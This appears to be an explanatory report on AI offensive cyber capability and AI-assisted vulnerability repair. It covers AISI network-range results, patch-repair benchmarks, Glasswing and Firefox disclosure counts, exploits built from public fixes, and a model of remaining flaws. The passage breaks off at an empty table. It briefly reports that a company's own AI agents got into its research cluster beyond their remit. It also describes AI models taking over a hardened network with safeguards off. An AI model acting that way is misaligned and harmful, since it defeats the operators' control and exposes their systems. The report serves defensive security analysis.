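| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
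| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the slightly older GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. RAND assumes a budget of $1,000 for its weakest grade of attacker, which would pay for nearly six GPT-6.2 Astra runs at $168 each.

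Besides trying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses about the network's defenses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. Hardening a project by removing every known weakness would not stop an attacker that can find new ones.

Other measurements also show rapid progress. AISI estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs to do them. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, whereas its previous estimate of the doubling time was eight months (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). A length that doubles every 4.7 months grows almost sixfold in a year.

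In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges in a test involving real software and hardware, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, which Irregular calls "Elite".

### How far the Zero Energy result carries over

The conditions of the test mostly helped the models, but a few worked against them.

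| Condition | Likely effect on the models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Helped |
| No people or AI systems responded to the attack | Helped |
| A setup error gave extra access at the start | Helped |
| One of Windows' built-in protections was off | Helped |
| The systems lacked software updates from September 2026 onward | Probably helped |
| The models had no internet access | Hindered |
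| No human expert guided them | Hindered |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, since it offered fewer ways in but was simpler to explore |

Because the safeguards were off, the result is a poor guide to what a member of the public could do. OpenAI says that in its tests, Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks. But a state may train or steal a model and could then leave out the safeguards, so tests without them are the right way to judge the threat from states.

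States without a frontier project may also get these capabilities soon. The Decoder reported that models anyone can download trailed the leading closed models by about seven months on The Last Ones. If that gap held, a downloadable model could match the Astra models around the middle of 2027. But AISI warns that its findings on the gap can't be used to predict whether downloadable models will repeat the most recent jumps.

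The setup error limits the result more, because it let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in through the outer ones. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an intruder with a foothold would. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version of the range will test starting from outside and from inside separately. For now, Zero Energy shows that the models can take over a hardened network from the inside, but it provides much less evidence about whether they can break in.

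Twelve successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if the true success rate on this range were below about 78 percent, since 0.78 to the 12th power is about 0.05. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so AISI would need to test many more networks to estimate how often the models beat hardened ones.

Even so, the result suggests that good standard practice may not be enough protection. Government specialists had reviewed the range's design, and AISI expected it to remain difficult for much longer than it did. A state-backed project with the same kind of protection should assume that a rival's AI could get from one compromised computer to the research systems within a day or two. But the project's owner can run the same attack first, for a few hundred dollars, to learn which weaknesses to fix.

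The test is weak evidence about air-gapped projects because AISI placed the attacking machine on the network. A saboteur would have to get something across the air gap, probably with the help of a person or a supplier. The draft Security Level 5 (SL5) standard would also keep unsigned code out of the most sensitive enclaves, and Zero Energy was far less isolated than that.

A frontier project is vulnerable in a way most isolated sites are not, because it already contains capable AI and the chips to run it. The agents that got into OpenAI's research cluster in July 2026 were the company's own, so an air gap around the whole company would not have kept them out of the cluster.

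The effect of active monitoring is the other large unknown. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no team watching for intruders. A good team might notice something during a 15-hour attack, and an agent trying to avoid detection would probably work more slowly. But a team may still respond slowly, as OpenAI did to its own agents in 2026.

AISI also did not measure damage. An intruder with administrative control of a research network could presumably copy or erase a great deal, but whether this would delay a project by six months, Delaney's threshold, depends on the project's backups and how quickly its staff can find the cause.

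### How AI repairs a flaw

An AI patching system usually starts with a program's source code and an input that makes the program fail. It then goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Reproduce the fault.** The system runs the program on the bad input. A monitoring tool stops the program when it misuses memory and lists the functions that were running.
2. **Locate the cause.** The model reads the code and works backward from the crash to the original mistake, which may be in a completely different part of the program.
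3. **Write a fix.** The model changes the code, ideally as little as possible.
4. **Run the tests.** The system rebuilds the program, tries the bad input again and runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, the model sees the error messages and tries again.
5. **Check more widely.** The system tries many variations of the bad input, in case one of them still works. It also checks that the program handles ordinary inputs as it should.

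The last step is the hardest, and some systems leave out much of it. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a real flaw in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby, to show what can go wrong. One part of mruby is supposed to pack long lists of values into a bundle, but because of one wrong number it sometimes failed to do so. Another part then crashed while trying to open the missing bundle.

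The human developer corrected the faulty packing rule, whereas an AI agent added a check where the program crashed. The check stopped the reported crash, but similar code elsewhere remained vulnerable, and the program could still use the wrong values without warning. The agent's patch would have passed step 4 and failed step 5.

Automated repair is older than today's AI models, but it used to work badly. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites an earlier test in which the best tools produced testable patches for about 20 percent of real vulnerabilities. Only about 44 percent of those patches fixed the flaw without breaking anything, so the overall success rate was less than 10 percent.

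### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, organized the AI Cyber Challenge to encourage the development of systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Security experts planted 63 newly written flaws in widely used open-source programs, so the models could not have memorized the correct fixes. DARPA reported that the teams' systems together found 54 of these flaws and fixed 43, or 68 percent of the total. No single team matched these combined results. The systems also found some real flaws that were already in the programs.

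Automatic checks can make such systems look better than they are. Shen and colleagues cite a later study of patches from the winning team's system and from Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent. In that study, 16 to 38 percent of the patches passed every automatic check but were wrong.

In early 2026, members of the winning team used the same 63 flaws to compare ten combinations of AI models and agent frameworks (the software that lets a model read files and run programs). Each agent received the code, the input that caused the crash and a record of the crash, and had up to three attempts to fix the flaw. The researchers reviewed all 630 results by hand (Team Atlanta, *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, 2026).

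The best agents correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws, or 71 percent, and the weakest fixed about 36. Claude Code with an older model had fixed 33 in the 2025 study. Even with the best agents, about 20 percent of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. The number that passed must therefore have been about

45 ÷ 0.8 = 56.

A project that trusted the automatic checks would think it had fixed 56 flaws, when 11 of the patches were in fact wrong.

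The researchers found 145 such patches across all ten agents and sorted them by what had gone wrong, placing some in more than one category. The most common problem, with 55 cases, was that the patch changed the program's normal behavior. In 38 cases the agent had treated the symptom rather than the cause, and in 28 it had added a check that was too weak.

A second AI can catch some of these mistakes. When Team Atlanta had a model choose among patches from several agents, the chosen patches were almost always better overall than any single agent's. Three agents worked about as well as ten. A correct patch is often easier to recognize next to an incorrect one, but comparing patches helps only if at least one agent has written a correct one.

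The team ran each combination only once, so differences of a few patches between agents could be due to luck.

### The study in which most patches failed

*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) reports much worse results. A Gemini Flash model wrote 319 patches for 64 known flaws in Java programs. Only 24.8 percent were fully correct according to automatic tests, while 51.4 percent failed both the security test and the test of normal function. Most of the others either did not compile into a working program or left the flaw open.

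Most of the patches that "failed both" tests were less destructive than that phrase suggests. A patch apparently failed the function test if it broke even one of the program's existing tests, and the average patch still passed 83 percent of them. The main weakness was that the model's code, though it mostly worked, did not remove the security flaw.

The model's success depended heavily on the type of flaw. It fixed 45 percent of flaws that made a program run forever, but none that came from failing to check inputs properly. Stopping an endless loop can be fairly mechanical, whereas checking an input requires knowing what the program should accept.

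The experiment also gave the model only a piece of code and the type of flaw, and allowed it one attempt at a corrected version. The model could not explore the rest of the program, run tests or learn from error messages. The results therefore apply to a small model answering a single prompt, and should not be used to estimate what a well-equipped agent can do.

### A stricter test of newer models

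*PatchBench*, which appeared in September 2026, tested the newest models that have detailed repair scores. Shen and colleagues asked 11 agents to repair 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, where memory errors are common. They chose flaws whose cause lay away from the point where the program crashed, so that agents could not succeed merely by adding a check at the crash point.

Shen and colleagues also tried to prevent agents from relying on memory. On an older set of public flaws, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the ones human developers had written, which suggests that the models had seen those fixes in training. The team therefore moved old flaws into newer versions of the same programs and rewrote the surrounding code.

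The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97 percent of cases but fully solved only 59 percent of them.

| Result | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaw and kept the program's behavior correct | 126 |
| Closed the flaw but made the program behave incorrectly | 48 |
| Stopped the original crash, but a variation still worked | 33 |
| Did not stop the original crash | 6 |

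The 33 patches in the third row are the most dangerous for security, because an owner might stop looking for flaws that are still open. But the 48 in the second row could also hurt an AI project. A patch that slightly changes a calculation in the training software could corrupt a model without an attack.

Raising the spending limit from $5 per flaw to as much as $25 barely improved the results, and there were 67 flaws that none of the 11 agents solved.

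Even with up-to-date models, the top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge solved only 30 to 48 percent of the flaws, fewer than the best general agents. One of the three, RoboDuck, used the same model as Codex but solved half as many. Team Atlanta found that the choice of model mattered more than the framework, but RoboDuck's result shows that a good model can still perform poorly in an unsuitable framework.

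### Why the success rates differ

The studies use different flaws and models, and they define success differently. Al-Maamari calls a patch correct if it passes the automatic tests, while the other two studies examine patches more closely. The table separates these two standards. For *PatchBench*, it compares two models in the same framework, OpenHands.

| Study and AI | Flaws | Passed automatic checks | Correct on closer examination |
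|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Maamari, small model with one prompt | 64 in Java | 25% | Not examined |
| Team Atlanta, 2025 baseline | 63 in C and Java | About 84% | 52% |
| Team Atlanta, best agents of early 2026 | 63 in C and Java | About 89% | 71% |
| Shen and colleagues, GPT-5 | 213 in C and C++ | 96% | 42% |
| Shen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | 213 in C and C++ | 98% | 58% |

The fair comparison for Al-Maamari's 25 percent is therefore 89 percent, not 71. Better models and the chance to run tests and try again probably account for much of the gap, though the flaws also differed. Shen and colleagues chose harder flaws for *PatchBench*, so its lower scores do not mean that repair got worse during 2026.

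In both studies that compare older and newer models, the share of patches that passed the automatic checks hardly changed, but the share that were correct rose by 16 to 19 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the automatic checks would have overestimated the older models and missed most of the improvement.

Stricter checks are harder to use outside a study. Shen and colleagues compared each patched program with a version they had already fixed correctly. A project repairing a newly discovered flaw has no correct version to compare against. It can try more variations of the bad input, compare patches from several agents and ask people to review the most important patches, but some wrong patches will probably get through.

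AI agents also have difficulty repairing programs built around AI models. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), agents tried to fix flaws in applications that act on a model's output. They often filtered out suspicious words instead of restricting what the application could do with the output, and many of their patches either broke the application or left the flaw open.

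There seems to be no comparable public repair test of GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol has the best repair score in *PatchBench*, 59 percent, but it failed every attempt on Zero Energy. Comparing its repair score with the Astra models' perfect record does not show that attackers are ahead, because the Astra models may be much better than Sol at repair as well.

A direct comparison would need an AI defender to watch and repair the same network that an AI attacker was trying to take over. The defender would also need to do more than write patches. Zero Energy's research section ran on Windows, for example, and a company that finds a flaw in Windows generally has to wait for Microsoft to fix it. Until then, the company can only change settings, restrict access or disconnect the affected computers.

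## AI bug fixing in software already in use

Since early 2026, companies and volunteers have used AI to look for flaws in programs that billions of people rely on. The models find flaws much faster than people can fix them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and employs its own engineers, has mostly kept up, while open-source projects that depend on volunteers have fallen far behind. A state-backed project would run on software maintained by paid engineers and software maintained by volunteers.

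A flaw goes through four stages before anyone is safer. A model flags a possible vulnerability, someone confirms that it is real, someone releases a fix, and the people who run the program install it. Announcements often give a figure for only one of these stages. Google's CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs code, produced 72 fixes in its first six months. In DARPA's follow-up to the AI Cyber Challenge, teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026. Comparing these figures does not show which effort did more, because they count different stages, and neither measures how many computers are now running a fix.

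Anthropic and Mozilla have run larger efforts and published more about them. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders early access to its Mythos Preview model. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Cisco among the partners, which use the model on their own products. Anthropic also scans open-source programs itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after the code. Mozilla separately used the same model to find and fix flaws in Firefox. The table compares Anthropic's open-source work with the first large batch of Firefox fixes.

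| Stage | Open-source programs, to November 2, 2026 | Firefox 150, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 37,966 candidates | 271 |
| Confirmed | 6,009 of the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed | 271 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, of which 3,225 had no outside review | 271 |
| Fixed | 629 | 271 |
| Installed | No count | No count |

The Firefox column includes only the flaws Mozilla chose to announce, so it leaves out any false alarms. But Mozilla fixed all the flaws it announced, while the open-source maintainers had fixed about one in eight of those reported to them.

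### The open-source backlog

On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) describes human review as the rate-limiting step. Six outside security firms reproduce each finding, assess its severity and write a report. They had confirmed more than 6,000 flaws by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed flaws to maintainers. It sent another 3,225 reports without this review, in some cases because maintainers had asked to receive findings unreviewed.

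The backlog has grown since the spring. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for May 22: 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three:

(629 − 97) ÷ 164 = 3.24 patches a day.

At that rate, the 4,458 reports still without a patch on November 2 would take 1,376 days to clear, or nearly four years, even if no more arrived.

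That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Many of the reports were recent, some are false alarms or describe flaws that a maintainer has good reason to leave unfixed, and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers release without announcing them. The share of reported flaws with a patch also doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but reports were still arriving more than six times as fast as patches.

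Anthropic said in its May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, that several maintainers were severely short of time and that some had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. Maintainers were already dealing with large numbers of worthless AI-written bug reports, which take seconds to produce and much longer to check. Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source foundations to help, and says it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the fixes.

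The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software within a month. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The update doesn't give the total number of flaws the partners had fixed, but it reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

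### Disputes over the counts

In May, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain.

Anthropic has since published details of some flaws, which let outsiders check part of its work. In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). The ledger had received only two bulk updates by then, which might explain some of the difference.

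Disagreement over severity is a bigger problem for estimating how much safer the software has become. Of the flaws that both rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. The maintainers know how people use their programs, so their ratings deserve more weight, though they also have a reason to play down flaws in their own work. Garrity also cites curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainer received five findings from Mythos and judged one to be a real vulnerability, one an ordinary bug and three wrong.

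The headline rate of valid findings, 94.2 percent, is therefore less impressive than it looks, because it includes flaws somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix. At least 18 of the findings Garrity examined had a patch before Anthropic reported them. In one such case, according to VulnCheck, the security company AISLE found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

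Even so, the published flaws include serious ones in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, and in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. An attacker could have used the wolfSSL flaw to impersonate a bank's website.

### Whether Firefox is running out of flaws

Firefox offers the best public evidence on whether repeated searches eventually stop finding new bugs. Mozilla has searched it with successive AI models since February 2026, and security researchers had already studied it for decades.

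In a small first round, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports from Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that 22 were security flaws, 14 of them rated high severity. Mozilla then built its own system, described in its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The system gives each copy of the model one file and asks it to find a flaw and build a test that triggers it. Requiring a working test filters out most of the plausible but mistaken reports that had made earlier attempts impractical. The system then removes duplicates and passes the findings to engineers.

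The system found many more flaws after Mozilla switched it to Mythos Preview. Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found by the model, of which Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Some of the 423 were 15 or 20 years old.

A high rating means that an ordinary action, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. The flaw alone may not be enough to take over a computer. Firefox runs web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the program, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take control inside the sandbox and another to get out.

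Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, took the April results as a sign that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla also told SecurityWeek that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. In May, however, Mozilla's engineers wrote that they "haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs".

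The share of vulnerabilities rated high had barely changed by the end of October. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists 167 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159, of which 108 were rated high, 52 moderate and seven low. The high-rated share was 65 percent, compared with 66 percent among Mythos Preview's findings in April. *Firefox 159 est là et corrige 167 failles de sécurité* (Claessens, 2026) reports that thirteen of the flaws could have let an attacker bypass the sandbox.

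Comparing the totals takes some care, because Mozilla changed both its counting and its schedule. In April it grouped most of the flaws it found itself under a few entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. By the third quarter it was publishing one entry per flaw, as explained by Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, who warn against using these entries to measure security. Three of Firefox 150's roughly 40 entries covered 316 flaws, so the new method would have given that release about 350 entries. Mozilla has also halved the time between releases, so the fair comparison is with two October releases. eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026) gives the figure for the earlier one:

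77 + 167 = 244.

By this rough count, the yield in October was about 30 percent below April's but still around ten times the monthly rate in 2025. The April figure included a much better model's first pass over decades of old code, so some decline was likely, but it was surprisingly small.

Newer models are probably part of the reason. Mozilla says it still uses frontier models to find flaws, and TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits OpenAI's tools with helping to find the flaws fixed in Firefox 159. The public counts don't separate old flaws that earlier models missed from mistakes in new code, or show how much computing power Mozilla used each month. They do show that one thorough search with a frontier model would not leave a large program nearly free of serious flaws.

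People outside Mozilla also kept finding flaws in Firefox. When Firefox 153 came out in July, Mozilla (2026) credited several named individuals with finding high-severity flaws, including ways to escape the sandbox. These individuals may have used AI too.

Some of Mozilla's earlier work did remove a whole kind of attack. Researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by altering shared templates that the privileged part of the browser relies on. Mozilla made those templates unchangeable by default instead of fixing each case separately. Mythos Preview tried this route many times and failed, according to Mozilla's records.

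### Why a fix takes so long

A model can now find a flaw in hours, but people are still needed to fix it and release the fix. In Firefox's bug-fixing campaign, over 100 people contributed code, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Most open-source projects have far fewer people. AI can draft a patch, but someone has to check it, because even the best agents in controlled tests got a substantial minority of patches wrong.

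Testing adds further delay, but it is needed because a patch that breaks a program can harm users more than the flaw would have. Browser makers first try a new version on a small group of users for several days. A hospital or bank may then do its own testing.

Disclosure norms also assume that people need time to write and install patches. Whoever finds a flaw usually gives the maintainer 90 days before publishing the details. If a patch comes sooner, the finder waits about 45 more days so that users can install it. These periods made sense when few people were likely to find the same flaw independently. With several AI models searching the same code, an attacker may find the flaw during the wait.

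Installing the fix is the last step and the one outsiders can observe least. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, and warns that this doesn't mean people have installed it. For the same reason, Mozilla keeps the details of fixed flaws private until most of its users have updated.

### Attacks made from published fixes

Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix when it enters the public code, which may be days before it reaches users. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether an AI model could turn these fixes into attacks before users received them (Ament, Edelman and Barry 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). It used GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. For all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, the model built a web page that could read a file from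 a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

The $1,000 figure excludes the more than $100,000 that Ament and colleagues spent on experiments and on building a realistic test environment. A similar amount spent on Google's Chrome browser produced no working attack. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's protections, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159. So after eight months of searching with stronger models, Mozilla had still left at least one flaw that a cheaper model could exploit.

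Both browsers now release updates weekly. A fix added to the public code just after one update can wait up to seven days for the next. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit from that fix would then have up to five days to use it before the next update. Many users take even longer to install the update.

Mozilla is changing how it releases fixes so that they reveal less to attackers. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026), summarizing a post by Holley, reports that Mozilla now withholds the tests that accompany a fix until the update is out, since a test can reveal how the flaw works. Mozilla also plans to release fixes for different layers of the browser's defenses at different times, but has set no date for this. An attacker who learned about a flaw inside the sandbox from one fix would then have to find a way out of the sandbox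 without help from another.

Keeping source code private protects software less than it used to. Ament and colleagues note that Anthropic has already shown Mythos working out flaws from Windows updates, whose source code is not public. They expect downloadable models to get better at this too.

### How an average can be negative

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated in 2026 that attackers now begin using a vulnerability seven days before a patch exists, on average. The number is negative because the count starts on the day of the patch. An attack ten days later counts as 10, and one that began 60 days earlier, while the flaw was still a zero-day, counts as −60. Suppose attackers used five flaws, with these invented times:

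(−60 − 10 + 5 + 10 + 20) ÷ 5 = −7 days.

Attackers used three of the five vulnerabilities only after the patch came out, and anyone who installed the patches within four days would have been safe from those three. Fast patching can therefore be well worth the effort even when the average is minus seven days. It would not protect against the other two, for which the owner would need another defense, such as isolation or monitoring.

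The estimate also covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used. Such figures leave out most vulnerabilities, and may leave out one that an intelligence service has quietly used for years.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, all of these delays affected PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites. Security researchers audited its code with OpenAI and Google models and reported two critical flaws. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). Fixing the problem may have taken longer than finding it. According to a Security NEXT headline, there were signs of the trouble in 2024, but it proved difficult to fix.

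News of the flaws leaked before the patches were ready. Many people feared that attackers with AI would work out the details before website owners could install the patches. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. The precaution was sensible, but it affected readers much as a mild attack would have.

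By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, October 2026). US authorities also warned that attackers were exploiting the flaw, according to another Security NEXT headline from that month.

The emergency response may have worked, at least against criminals who scan the whole internet for victims. But five days is a short period, and mass exploitation is the wrong measure for a project defending against a foreign state. A state would be more likely to use the flaw secretly against a few valuable targets.

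The flaw also affected other companies' products. Security NEXT lists Palo Alto Networks' firewall software among them, with fixed versions coming out in stages. An organization that didn't use PHP in its own programs could still have had to wait for a patch to its firewall.

### Which delays a state-backed project could avoid

A project that runs its own machines can skip some of these steps, depending on who controls the code.

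| Step | The project's own code | Open-source code | Closed software and chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Project | Project | Mostly the supplier |
| Write the fix | Project | Project, in its own copy | Supplier |
| Test the fix | Project | Project | Supplier, then project |
| Disclose it | Unnecessary | Optional | On the supplier's schedule |
| Install it | Project | Project | Project, once the fix arrives |

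The easiest improvement for the project to make is installing fixes faster. It has no customers who postpone updates, and its training runs already survive several failures a day. It could patch its spare machines, swap them in and then patch the ones they replaced. It would still need to test each fix before installing it.

The project could also repair its own copy of an open-source program without waiting for the volunteers who maintain it. Some evidence suggests that owners patch their code faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool for scanning and repairing a company's own code, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By about the same date, maintainers had patched 97 of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found in open-source software. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic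 doesn't give the severity of the 2,100 vulnerabilities or say how many of the patches were correct.

If the project repaired a program privately, it would have to merge its changes into every new version, which could become a large job across hundreds of programs. Keeping the fixes secret would stop attackers from studying them, but it would leave everyone else vulnerable, including the project's suppliers. A government might prefer secrecy so that its own hackers could use the flaws abroad.

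Checking would remain the main limit on AI bug fixing in software that the project controls. A state can pay for many more reviewers than a volunteer project can, but reviewers need to know the code, and requiring security clearances would shrink the pool of candidates. Mozilla needed more than 100 contributors for a single browser that its engineers already knew well.

Flaws in suppliers' products are harder to fix. The project would depend on suppliers for network equipment, operating systems such as Windows, and the software built into chips, which manufacturers often lock so that only they can change it. Several of these suppliers are Glasswing partners and are searching their own products for flaws. A government could pay them to work faster or demand fixes before other customers get them, but it could not make the repairs itself without their source code and keys. If a flaw were in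 the network equipment that connects the training chips, disconnecting that equipment while waiting for a fix would stop the training run.

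## Whether a defender can run out of bugs to fix

A project that installs every fix on the day it arrives still has the flaws that nobody has found. AI might find nearly all of them if the software contains only a few, leaving a saboteur nothing to use, but if there are thousands, the saboteur can probably find one that the defender missed. Security experts disagreed about which is true long before AI could search for flaws.

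### Sparse and dense flaws

Schneier (2014), in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, raised the question during a debate over whether the US government should report the zero-days it finds or keep them for its own hackers. If flaws are sparse, each fix removes one of only a few ways in, quite possibly one a rival knows about. If flaws are dense, two countries searching the same program will mostly find different ones, so a country that fixes the flaws it finds barely hurts the other.

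Schneier thought that flaws were plentiful but that some were easier to find than others, so tools that removed the easy ones would still help a lot. People searching at the same time sometimes find the same flaw. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other.

Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) argues that flaws are sparse in any one program, so a determined search can secure OpenSSL or the Chrome browser, but that there is an enormous amount of code in the world and people keep writing more. This is encouraging for a state-backed project, which has to secure only the code it runs. However, AI found hundreds of flaws in Firefox, even though it was also among the most closely studied programs in the world.

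There are ways to estimate how many flaws a program has left. Schneier (2015), in *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?*, drew attention to several proposed by the security researcher Dan Geer. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* explains one of them, which compares two searches of equal effort. Suppose each search finds the same share p of the flaws that are still there, and that the owner fixes the first batch before the second search starts. If the program began with N flaws, the first search finds n₁ = pN and the second finds n₂ = p(N − n₁). Solving for N gives

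N = n₁² ÷ (n₁ − n₂).

If the first team finds 80 flaws and the second finds 60, the program started with 80² ÷ 20 = 320, of which 180 remain. If an AI system finds 800 flaws and then 720 in another program, that program started with 8,000, of which 6,480 remain. The second program has far more flaws left, even though the searchers fixed over ten times as many.

The formula fails if the second search is better than the first. WeLiveSecurity (2026) reports that a team at Arizona State University found about 300 flaws in the Linux kernel with older GPT models, about 600 after giving the models a better workflow, and about 1,000 after also training them on known vulnerabilities. For the first two counts, the formula gives an estimate of minus 300 flaws. While search methods improve this quickly, the count can rise even if the supply of flaws is limited, and a fall shows only that a particular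 method is running out of flaws it can find.

### How long zero-days last

The best data on secret flaws come from before AI could search for them well. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) uses a private group's 2002–2016 records of more than 200 zero-day exploits, which are programs that use such flaws to break in. An exploit and its underlying flaw lasted 6.9 years on average after the group found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5.

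Outsiders rarely found the same flaws. In the median year, they discovered and disclosed 5.76 percent of the group's stock. The figure was under 1 percent for a 90-day period and 40 percent when Ablon and Bogart treated all 14 years as one period. (An average life of 6.9 years would suggest that about one flaw in seven becomes public each year, more than twice the 5.76 percent. The yearly figures varied widely, so their median is a rough guide.)

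Other estimates of a flaw's average life are much shorter. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard that the average was closer to one year, with a maximum of three. A later RAND report gives historic averages of about three years for flaws in two kinds of IT infrastructure. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that Ablon and Bogart's sample is small and may be unusual, and that it records when flaws became public. An AI project needs to know how often a rival's intelligence service finds the same flaw, but the service would not disclose it.

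Ablon and Bogart say the low overlap could mean that flaws are dense or very hard to find. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay on what Mythos Preview means for security, gives a more hopeful explanation. Skilled searchers were so scarce that attackers and defenders each examined only a little of the world's code, and seldom the same parts. AI could let a defender examine all of it. If so, we can infer little from the low overlap of 2002 to 2016 about a project that searches its own software with a frontier model every week.

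### A model of the remaining flaws

A simple model shows what the defender would need to achieve. The numbers are invented, and the model illustrates the argument without predicting anything.

Programmers add b new flaws a year. The defender finds and fixes each flaw at a rate f, so a flaw lasts 1/f years on average. The attacker independently finds each one at a rate a. If S is the number of unfixed flaws and H is the number of those that the attacker knows, then

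dS/dt = b − fS

dH/dt = a(S − H) − fH.

In the first equation, S grows with new mistakes and shrinks with fixes. In the second, H grows as the attacker discovers flaws and shrinks when the defender happens to fix one that the attacker knew. Both numbers eventually settle, at

S = b/f and H = ab ÷ (f(a + f)).

With 20 new flaws a year, f = 0.2 and a = 0.1, there are 100 unfixed flaws and the attacker knows about 33 of them. The table shows how these numbers change when AI changes the rates. The last column gives the chance that the attacker knows no unfixed flaws at a given moment, which is e^(−H) if flaws arrive at random and independently.

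| Case | b | f | a | Unfixed flaws | Known to attacker | Chance attacker knows none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
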